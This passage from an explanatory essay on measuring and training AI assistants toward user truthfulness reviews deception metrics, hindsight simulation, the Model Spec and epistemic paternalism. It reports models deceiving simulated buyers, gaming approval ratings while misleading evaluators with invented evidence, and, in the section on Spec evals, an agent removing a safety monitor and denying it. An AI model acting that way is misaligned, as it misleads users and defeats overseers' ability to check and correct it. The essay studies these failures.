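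Users also need a basis for their trust. Marchal and colleagues argue that it should be demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, and good intellectual conduct, such as honesty about uncertainty. Users can seldom find out how often an assistant is wrong about drug doses, whereas a patient can check whether a doctor has a licence. A developer could publish error rates for each subject and show them to a random half of users. If those users then checked more answers on the assistant's weak subjects but no more on its strong ones, they would be basing their trust on evidence.

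## Automatic belief measures and training on them

Researchers have to ask people to find out what they believe, but a developer can't question every user after every conversation, and a model may be trained on thousands of conversations that no person reads. Developers therefore need an automatic estimate of how a conversation would change someone's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues classified Claude transcripts mostly by what the assistant had said, whereas a belief measure estimates what a listener would think afterwards.

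*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure of this kind from conversations between two language models. One plays a speaker with something to gain, such as a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and the other plays a trusting listener. The researchers write a list of facts, such as whether the house has a garage, and show it only to the speaker. After each of the speaker's messages, a model reads the conversation and estimates which facts the listener now believes.

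Belief misalignment is the change in the listener's distance from the truth, divided by the number of messages:

(Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ before|) / n.

Here φᵢ is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the listener's belief in it, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. Only the listener's beliefs at the beginning and end of the conversation count, so a seller who misleads a buyer but corrects the mistake before the end receives no penalty.

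Suppose a house has a garage, a noisy street and a damp basement. The buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of three statements and hears three messages from one of these sellers:

- An honest seller describes all three features correctly.
- A selective seller mentions the garage, answers a question about noise by praising the bakery nearby, and says that the basement has just been repainted.
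- A clumsy liar is honest about the garage and the basement but calls the street quiet while a lorry rumbles past.

| | Honest seller | Selective seller | Clumsy liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final credence in "It has a garage" (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Final credence in "The street is quiet" (false) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Final credence in "The basement is dry" (false) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total distance from the truth (1.5 at the start) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
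| Belief misalignment | −0.43 | +0.07 | −0.40 |
| False statements | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average belief change per message | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Counting false statements flags the clumsy liar, whom the buyer didn't believe, but misses the selective seller. Measuring any change in belief makes the honest seller look slightly worse than the other two, because the buyer learned the most from that conversation. Only belief misalignment identifies the selective seller as the one who left the buyer worse informed. A developer who also cares about lies that nobody believes still needs to count false statements.

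Abdulhai and colleagues give a similar example about a laptop. A customer asks about a touchscreen, and a support agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel" without saying whether it responds to touch. The customer ends up believing the laptop has all five features on the list, although it has only two.

### What the deception scores mean

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Mistral model. The models tried to sell a house, give nutrition advice, raise money for a charity or bargain over books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations.

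| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.74 |
| Share of messages a model judged deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages containing a falsehood | 0.61 |
| A model's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

With only 60 conversations, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over the next measure is uncertain. The comparison also shows only that belief misalignment matches people's idea of deception. No real buyers took part, so the comparison can't show whether the estimated beliefs match what a buyer would have thought.

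The paper's two headline findings are that models deceived in about 26% of turns even with harmless instructions, and that models trained with human feedback still had a deception rate of 43%. Averaging the paper's results for the four tasks gives 26% for the share of messages that a model judged deceptive and 0.43 for belief misalignment. The second number is a score from 0 to 1, not a percentage of turns or conversations. It also doesn't show that preference training made models more deceptive, since belief misalignment averages about 0.41 for the six models with further training and 0.43 for the two without it.

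The scale is a bigger problem. Raw scores in the housing task generally ran from about −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If they stretched that range evenly, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67. Seven of the eight models scored below that, so their buyers would have ended up better informed on average, even though the paper describes these scores as levels of deception.

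In the housing task, five of the eight models playing the seller got higher deception scores when the researchers told them to be honest than when they told them to lie. The largest tuned Llama model scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the instruction to be honest may have backfired, but a fault in the measure could also explain it. It would be worth having people read those conversations before anyone used the score to train a model.

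### Training a seller on belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues used the score to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They had it sell houses to simulated buyers and rewarded it for low belief misalignment. They trained it on about 9,700 pairs of conversations and held back another 2,400 for testing.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
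| Meta's own tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Rewarded for low belief misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The reported 77.6% reduction compares the last seller with Meta's tuned version. Like a percentage change in degrees Celsius, this figure depends on where zero is on the scale. If the rescaling was even, buyers learned from both sellers, but about three times as much per message from the one trained on the measure.

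Success at the task fell by about a quarter. This may be unavoidable, because an honest seller will attract fewer buyers to a house with a damp basement. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved more than half of the improvement without reducing success. The researchers trained and tested the seller in one task with simulated buyers, so they can't say whether it would inform real people better or behave differently as a general assistant.

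### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang and colleagues changed the timing of the rating rather than estimating beliefs. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, produced the shopping chatbot whose ratings stayed high after buyers learned the outcome.

In hindsight simulation, a simulated shopper decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the shopper rates the chatbot only after learning the result. A shopper who buys a television because the chatbot falsely claimed it has 8K resolution is then disappointed and gives a low rating, but might have given a high one at the end of the chat. For this to work, the simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot claimed. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the language model's prompt.

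Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be perfect, because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's claims and so don't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. The errors can still do harm, because if the simulator wrongly treats a television as having 8K resolution, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it.

The researchers measured the result for the shopper with a score they call true utility. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable item costs $800 scores 0.8. These are the results for a chatbot built on Llama 2, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

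| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During ordinary preference training, satisfaction rose steadily while shoppers' true utility fell below what they would have got by buying nothing. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Even the smaller simulator, which predicted outcomes less accurately, made true utility positive.

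The study with 200 people supports the simulated results. True utility also differed, at −0.16 for people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for those who used the other chatbot. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% in the first group and 23% in the second.

A user can get a good outcome while holding false beliefs. In the main version of the method, a shopper learns only whether the chosen item meets the requirement. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues published, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer overpaid by $180 but had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher met the requirement. The researchers also tested a version that reveals the facts about every item, which should catch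 such errors. Revealing all the facts is possible in a shop with three dishwashers, but nobody can tell a patient how the treatments they turned down would have worked.

### Models that learned to convince evaluators

In 2024, Wen and colleagues published what became a well-known example of approval rising without accuracy. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged whether the answers were right:

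| Task and source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

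The experiment is weaker evidence about preference training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

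Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general preference votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little but still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the shortened stories don't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the other two versions.

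Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers, but this is weak evidence about what happens when a developer's reward model can see the material it is judging. The result does show how an automatic belief measure can fail. A model that estimates whether a listener has moved towards the truth will give the best scores to whatever sounds most convincing unless it has a reliable source for the truth.

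### Simulated listeners and real people

An automatic measure also needs a listener whose beliefs change roughly as a person's would. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their credence in a claim after every message from GPT-5, which was trying to change their minds. About half barely changed their credence. The others changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back.

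Language models playing the listener behaved differently. Moore and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a crude persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The crude persuader changed the ordinary simulated listener's credence more than GPT-5 did. For example, the listener's credence in government censorship of the internet was about 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments, but repetition alone raised it to 0.92. The researchers didn't test the crude persuader on people, but few people would abandon a firm opinion just because someone contradicted it four times.

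Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener that keeps a network of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims, treats each claim as evidence about particular beliefs and updates their probabilities. Bare repetition moved this listener less than GPT-5's arguments did. In a ranking of six persuaders, the one that relied on repetition came first or second with the two ordinary simulated listeners and last with this one.

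An assistant trained with simulated listeners who accept any flat statement could learn to correct users in a single sentence, which real users might ignore. There is still little evidence that the new listener is more realistic. A language model rated its behaviour about as humanlike as that of real people, but its average error in reproducing particular people's final beliefs was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary simulated listeners.

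Liang and colleagues report much closer agreement between simulated and real people. Their simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of participants in all ten scenarios they checked, and took the same actions 95% of the time. But each scenario had 30 participants, and the majority preference doesn't show how many disagreed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and that more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic.

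Training an assistant with more realistic simulated users can improve it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with, then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model playing a user, people preferred the trained copy over the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it was a model fitted to real users' messages, they preferred the trained copy 58% of the time.

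Suh and colleagues measured approval rather than accuracy. On a separate set of real users' tasks, the more realistic simulated user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference to maths or coding. A simulated user that writes like a person doesn't necessarily reproduce how people's beliefs change, so developers would have to fit it to records of people's beliefs as well as their messages.

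### Errors in the list of facts

A belief measure compares users' beliefs with a list of facts, so an error in the list can make good advice look deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their description of the nutrition task that cutting out all carbohydrates doesn't boost energy, but the answer key for one of their published conversations lists the opposite as true. In that conversation, a simulated nutritionist warned that cutting out carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy and recommended a balanced diet. The patient stopped believing that cutting them out would help, and the nutritionist's score got worse.

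The rest of the nutritionist's positive score, 0.33, came from a different error. The nutritionist had called exercise one of the best ways to boost energy and recommended it again in the last message. After that message, the estimate of the patient's belief in exercise switched from true to false. The patient had said they didn't want to exercise, and the model estimating their beliefs may have treated that preference as a belief. The researchers use this conversation to show that their measure detects subtle deception, but both changes that raised the nutritionist's score were measurement errors.

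Mistakes like these matter more in training than in an evaluation. If 5% of the entries in a list are wrong, an evaluation will be slightly inaccurate, but training will reward the assistant for talking people into those falsehoods, even when the assistant started out with the right answer. Developers could reduce the risk by having experts recheck the entries that a capable model most often disagrees with, and by leaving out questions the experts can't settle.

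### Easy facts and important ones

Belief misalignment gives every fact the same weight, so training on it rewards an assistant for teaching people whatever they will accept most easily. Suppose a homeowner is 90% sure that a gas heater is safe to use in a closed room. Five careful messages might lower that credence from 0.9 to 0.5, reducing the distance from the truth by 0.4. The assistant could instead use those messages to teach five uncontroversial facts about the heater, such as its weight and the length of its guarantee. If each fact moves a credence from 0.5 to 1, the total distance falls by 2.5.

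Training would favour the warning only if the safety claim had more than 6.25 times the weight of each minor fact. Such weights help only with dangers that developers have foreseen. If the list for a conversation about a house covers only the garage, the garden and the noise, the seller gets no reward for mentioning that the roof leaks.

Dividing by the number of messages also gives a seller who misleads the buyer an incentive to prolong the conversation. If the buyer ends up wrong about two more facts, the penalty is 0.5 after four messages but 0.25 after eight, so the seller can halve it by chatting about the neighbourhood for four more messages. Using the total change instead of the average would remove this incentive.

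### When informing becomes persuading

If an assistant is rewarded only for how close users' final beliefs are to the truth, it can earn the reward with good evidence, flattery or an invented quotation from a doctor. Training will favour whichever works best on the user. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select the political messages it predicted would change people's minds most, which made their models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Adding a list of true answers to such a reward would direct the persuasion towards those answers without changing the methods.

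The formula for belief misalignment rewards exaggeration when the speaker is unsure, because it uses the absolute distance between the user's belief and the truth. Suppose an assistant has good grounds for being 70% confident that a rash is harmless. If it leaves the user 70% confident, the expected distance is 0.42. If it makes the user certain, the expected distance is only 0.30, so training would favour false certainty. With the Brier score, which squares the distance, the expected losses are 0.21 and 0.30, so training would favour the honest answer. This problem didn't arise in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment because the seller had a complete list of facts, but an ordinary assistant is often unsure.

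Even an assistant trained with the Brier score could learn to persuade users of answers that are wrong. Training questions need known answers, and an assistant that usually gets them right will earn most of its reward by making people confident. Suppose it then gets 60% of harder questions right and leaves users 95% sure of every answer. Their average Brier loss will be 0.36, compared with 0.25 if they had stayed at 50%.

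Developers can counter this by including questions on which the assistant is often wrong, so that training also rewards it for expressing doubt. They can separately penalize false statements and invented evidence, whether or not the listener ends up with the right belief. They can also give some simulated listeners good evidence against the assistant's answer and check that these listeners can still resist it.

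### Training on what real users come to believe

Training on the beliefs of real users, measured some time after the conversation, would avoid the faults of simulated listeners. A brief literature search found no work that does this, though some may exist. *BASIS* (2026) comes fairly close, describing training that rewards a model for working out what a user believes and for solving the user's problem, but the conversations are generated. A model could also earn the reward for working out beliefs by recognizing that a user has the wrong dose in mind, without correcting the mistake.

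A developer could start by surveying volunteers. Each would give credences in a few claims, discuss the subject with a randomly assigned version of the assistant, and give credences again a week later. The developer would then train a reward model to predict, from the conversation, how much each person's Brier loss had fallen. This reward model would replace the one that predicts approval in ordinary preference training. Without random assignment, the reward model might mostly learn which subjects are easy.

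A developer can also survey a sample of users to correct an automatic measure that it applies to everyone. Suppose a model estimates that users' Brier loss fell by 0.050 on average across 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, the model estimates a fall of 0.052, but surveys show a fall of 0.030. The model is overestimating by about 0.022, so a better estimate for all the conversations is 0.028. If the model's estimates correlate with the survey results at 0.7, using the estimates roughly halves the number of people the developer has to survey for the same precision.

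The developer would need a new sample after each round of training. When training raises an assistant's score, part of the increase will come from users learning more and part from the model overestimating what they learned. A correction calculated before that training would miss the second part.

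## When truthfulness should outweigh what a user prefers

A developer that can train an assistant to make users' beliefs more accurate still has to decide what the assistant should do when a user wants something else. People ask for stories, one side of an argument, comfort, silence about a diagnosis, and sometimes agreement. A truthfulness norm requires an assistant not to mislead users, and in some versions to correct them, even when they would prefer otherwise.

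Such a norm can demand a little or a lot. From weakest to strongest, an assistant might have a duty to:

1. state nothing false;
2. avoid misleading people through what it selects or leaves out;
3. correct a user's mistake unasked;
4. steer the user towards the truth, for instance by hiding evidence they might misread or by pressing them until they give in.

Five requests show how much depends on which duty is at issue:

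- A novelist wants a scene in which a village healer cures diabetes with cinnamon.
- A student wants the strongest case for banning cars from the city centre, for a school debate.
- A woman whose husband has died of a heart attack wants to hear that nothing could have saved him.
- A man with cancer wants help with his scan report but doesn't want to know how long he is likely to live.
- A father plans to run a petrol generator in the garage during a power cut, with the garage door open, and wants the assistant to agree that this is safe. It isn't, because carbon monoxide can seep into the house where his children are asleep.

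These answers seem reasonable, though people will disagree about some of them:

| Request | State nothing false | Don't mislead by selection | Correct mistakes unasked | Steer towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnamon scene | Not within the story | Not within the story | If the novelist believes in the cure | No |
| Debate brief | Yes | The student has waived this | If the student relies on a false figure | No |
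| Comfort | Yes | Yes, but kind truths can come first | If a decision depends on it | No |
| Prognosis | Yes | The man has waived this for one fact | If a decision depends on it, and after asking him | No |
| Generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with reasons and a plain warning |

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant to write a scene in which a healer cures diabetes with cinnamon. The assistant can write it without lying, because a sentence in a story isn't a claim about the world. If the novelist then asks how much cinnamon a diabetic aunt should take, the question is about a real person, and the assistant should explain that cinnamon can't replace her medicine.

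The debate brief can leave out the case for cars because the student asked for a one-sided brief and knows what is missing. But the student hasn't agreed to invented statistics, and can't consent on behalf of other people who read or hear the brief. The audience at a debate will hear the other side, but if the same text becomes a leaflet, its readers may not.

The assistant can't know whether anything could have saved the woman's husband, so it shouldn't tell her that nothing could. It can truthfully tell her that people often mistake a heart attack for indigestion. That doesn't fully answer her question, but pressing the point wouldn't help her with any decision she has to make. It would be different if she mentioned having chest pains herself.

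The assistant can leave out the prognosis without misleading the man, because he knows that the assistant is leaving it out, but telling him that he will recover would mislead him. The father's case is the only one where the user's preference should count for almost nothing, and even there the assistant only needs to disagree and explain why.

### Arguments for overriding a preference

Alvin Goldman, who developed veritism, also made epistemic paternalism a subject of debate with his paper *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991). He applies the term to people who control what an audience hears and replace the audience's judgment with their own to improve its beliefs. His main example is a trial, where an American judge can keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk that it will prejudice or confuse the jurors substantially outweighs its value as proof.

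Hiding true information can make people's beliefs more accurate when they would overreact to it. Suppose jurors think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and an old conviction should double the odds, which would bring them to 46%. If the jurors would instead multiply the odds by ten, they would end at 81%, which is 35 points too high. If they never learn of the conviction, they stay at 30%, which is 16 points too low.

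Goldman doesn't defend every such practice. Much depends on how reliable the controller is and how well the audience would manage alone. A court also has protections that a chat lacks, since its rules are public, lawyers can object to a ruling, and a higher court can reverse it. If an assistant leaves something out without saying so, the user doesn't know to object.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) explains why people might need help they haven't asked for. People are prone to bias but tend to think they are less biased than others, so they are unlikely to adopt a remedy voluntarily. Ahlstrom-Vij counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with how people inquire, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. He considers such a practice justified if it doesn't conflict with moral and practical reasons, and if the evidence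 makes it highly likely that some people will end up better informed and nobody worse informed.

The last condition is hard to meet because even a reliable source leaves some people worse informed. An assistant that makes users' beliefs more accurate on average could therefore fail a strict reading of Ahlstrom-Vij's test.

But most of what a truthful assistant does needs no such defence. Goldman's judge withholds information from the jury, whereas an assistant that corrects the father gives him more information and leaves him free to ignore it. An assistant that declines to say something false is limiting only its own speech. It engages in epistemic paternalism when it hides evidence or keeps pressing someone until they give in.

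Harm to other people is a stronger reason to override a preference. The father can accept risks for himself, but his children haven't accepted any. The same applies to a nurse who wants agreement about a patient's dose, or a landlord who wants to hear that a faulty boiler is safe for the tenants. Overriding these users' preferences isn't paternalism, because the assistant is protecting someone else. Even Goldman's trial partly fits this pattern, because the rule protects the defendant as well as the jury's accuracy.

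Users may also regret getting what they wanted. For example, most people who bought an item on the advice of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which was trained on approval, then chose to return it. Someone who asks an assistant to agree with them might likewise wish later that it had refused.

However, regret is an unreliable guide, because the father will never regret the reassurance if the wind happens to clear the garage, even though the reassurance was just as dangerous. People can also regret being told, and while an assistant can give a withheld prognosis later, it can't make the man forget one he has heard. The possibility of regret is therefore a better reason to speak up when a decision is imminent and hard to undo than when nothing depends on the belief yet.

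### A standard for what assistants state

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue that society should hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness, in some ways higher than those for people. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An honest system states only what it believes, so a system that has learned the wrong dose of a drug can honestly state that dose. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Truthfulness is easier to check because nobody has to establish what the system believes or intends.

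No system can avoid every mistake, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that current AI systems should have been able to recognise as such. This standard would rise as the technology improved. Institutions could test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards.

Their proposal mainly concerns the duty not to say anything false. A system could meet that duty by declining to answer, and it wouldn't have to volunteer the prognosis or interrupt the novelist. The duty would also allow the seller to praise a bakery when a buyer asks about noise, since every sentence is true. The proposal accepts somewhat weaker protection against misleading users so that outsiders can apply the rule.

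### Four objections

People sometimes have good reasons for not wanting to know something. Each child of a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal and incurable brain disorder, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have, but most people at risk don't take it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) entitles patients to information about their health and requires doctors to respect a wish not to receive it, though national law can make exceptions in the patient's interests.

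John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001) that autonomy cannot support a right not to know, because people who lack important information have less control over their lives. Roberto Andorno replies in *The Right Not to Know* (2004) that the choice not to know can itself be autonomous. Andorno's position fits the man with cancer, who understands what kind of fact he is declining to hear and can change his mind.

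A better reply to the objection is that the right not to know doesn't include a right to be told something false. The man can ask not to be told his prognosis, but the father is asking the assistant to confirm an error. The right also weakens when other people are at risk, as when a bus driver would rather not know whether their blackouts are seizures.

An assistant can undermine a user's right not to know if it asks "Do you want to know your prognosis?" only when the news is bad, because the user can then infer the answer from the question. A clinic can avoid this by asking every patient before a test, and an assistant can ask before it discusses any report, good or bad.

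The next objection is that whoever decides what is true will sometimes be wrong or biased. Abdulhai and colleagues' answer key contradicted their own description of the nutrition task, and the automated fact-checker in Lin and colleagues' election study gave passages a score of zero partly because they were one-sided. Evans and colleagues themselves worry that a powerful group could take control of the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda.

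This objection is much stronger against steering than against correcting. Suppose an assistant is right in 80% of its disagreements with users about yes-or-no questions. If it steers users so effectively that they always give in, they end up right 80% of the time. If it instead gives its reasons and lets them decide, and they accept 90% of its correct claims and reject half of its mistaken ones, they end up right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time.

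On these assumptions, giving reasons leads to more accurate beliefs than steering does if the assistant is right in less than about 83% of disagreements. Above that, steering leads to more accurate beliefs, by seven percentage points when the assistant is right 95% of the time. People who object to steering by a very reliable assistant therefore need a reason other than accuracy, such as the value of epistemic autonomy.

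A related worry is that an assistant's mistake can reach far more people than one doctor's. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in early 2025. If it was wrong about a pair of medicines and one in 10,000 of those users asked about them, 50,000 people would get the same wrong answer. They also couldn't discover the mistake by comparing answers, as the patients of 50,000 different doctors could.

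However, agreeing with users is also a policy that one company applies to millions of people, and the GPT-4o update spread that policy within days. A developer can at least correct a known factual error for everyone at once. The number of people affected is a stronger reason for an assistant to stay neutral on contested questions, where no later evidence will expose a mistake, than to avoid correcting someone about carbon monoxide.

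Finally, users may leave a frank assistant for a more flattering one, and it can't inform them once they stop using it. In an invented example, a frank assistant reduces its users' Brier loss by 0.08, while a softer version reduces it by 0.04 but keeps every user. Users who leave the frank assistant switch to a rival that increases their loss by 0.02. If a share s of users stay, the frank assistant's average benefit is 0.08s − 0.02(1 − s), which equals the softer version's 0.04 when s is 0.6. The frank version therefore does more good if fewer than 40% of users leave.

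No experiment described so far measured how many users would leave a frank assistant, and a developer may be able to keep more of them by softening the assistant's tone. A shared standard would also reduce the commercial advantage of flattery because rivals would have to meet it too, which is a reason to set a minimum across the industry instead of relying on each company's restraint.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

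OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, shows how a developer can turn these judgments into policy. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it:

| Rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Don't lie, including by deliberately withholding important information | OpenAI, a developer or a user, by explicit instruction |
| Don't be sycophantic | The same |
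| Take an objective point of view by default | The same |
| Don't encourage self-harm, delusions or mania | Nobody |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Nobody |

A "developer" here is a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's models. Rules about things like style have less authority, and the model can set them aside if the context suggests that a user would like something different. The model needs an explicit instruction to depart from its defaults on honesty and objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An explicit request keeps the change visible to the person who asked for it.

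The Spec's examples cover most of the five requests. The model can invent government statistics for a satirist, because nobody expects them to be true. It can also write a user a one-sided argument for limiting buildings to three storeys. But white lies are against the rules. When a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model should say that it can't predict her response and offer to talk about rebuilding trust, rather than assure him that she will.

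The man with cancer can ask the model not to mention his prognosis, because an explicit instruction overrides the ban on withholding information. The father can override the rule against sycophancy by telling the model to agree with everything he says. That instruction would not override the rule about imminent harm, so the model must still avoid advice that could cause immediate physical injury if it is wrong.

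That rule also sometimes requires the model to speak up unasked. It should warn a user who is streaming video from beneath unsteady scaffolding, but stay silent about a pan the user has left on a lit stove until it sees black smoke. For delusions, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing the belief. If a user thinks that newsreaders can hear their thoughts, the model might ask about times when the newsreaders mentioned nothing related.

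Users have less protection from false beliefs that do slower damage. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that the government guarantees her investment, and tells the model to stop contradicting her. She is in no immediate physical danger and isn't delusional, so neither of the unbreakable rules clearly applies. The closest rule she can't override is a developer-level rule that the model should give financial information instead of definitive advice, usually with a short disclaimer.

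Businesses can also override honesty without the user's agreement. In one of the Spec's examples, the model should comply when a company tells it to call itself Fred and to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. In another, a company has the model argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know that the company has changed the model's default. OpenAI notes that some deception of this kind breaks its separate usage policies, which can lead to action against the business. But in these cases the model puts a company's preference ahead of truthfulness, which is harder to justify than doing so for the user's own preference.

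Confidentiality can also outweigh honesty. If an instruction is explicitly confidential and the model can't give a good answer without revealing it, the model should preferably refuse. If even refusing would reveal the instruction, the model should mislead by omission or, as a last resort, lie. OpenAI expects this to happen almost only when someone is trying to extract the instruction.

OpenAI also limits its own power. It has promised never to use its standing instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is the same as the objection about one company's influence, and OpenAI responds by leaving most choices to users and businesses.

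### Later versions of the Spec

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The larger revision came on 29 October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the rules around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency.

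Objectivity remains a strong default in OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. The new version also has more guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. This could conflict with objectivity, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement.

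The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the system of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules. A new passage addresses paternalism. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can raise that possibility and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. This gives the argument from regret some weight but doesn't let the model use it to justify steering the user.

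Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. The generator is also an easy case, since almost everyone agrees about it. Requests like the investor's are harder because the harm is serious but slow, and the user has clearly asked the model to stop.

### Testing whether models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether models comply with its Model Spec. The test covers 225 clauses of the Spec with 596 short conversations, each with a note describing a compliant reply. GPT-5 Thinking uses the Spec and the note to score the model's reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

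| Model | Replies that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI has since released newer models. Part of the improvement is due to changes in the Spec after the company trained the older models. The model that did the grading also received the highest score, and it may have favoured its own style. Human reviewers checked the notes against sample replies, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

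The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so it provides little evidence about any single rule, such as the one against sycophancy. The conversations are simple and everyday, and no one tries to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight conversations by importance or by how often each situation occurs. A model could pass 87% of the conversations and fail mostly on the important ones.

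Like the benchmarks for user agency, the test grades replies, not users' beliefs. OpenAI runs separate tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, and concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company disclosed, a week before the October 2026 revision, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

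### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
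4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Another provision bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where this distorts their behaviour and significant harm is likely.

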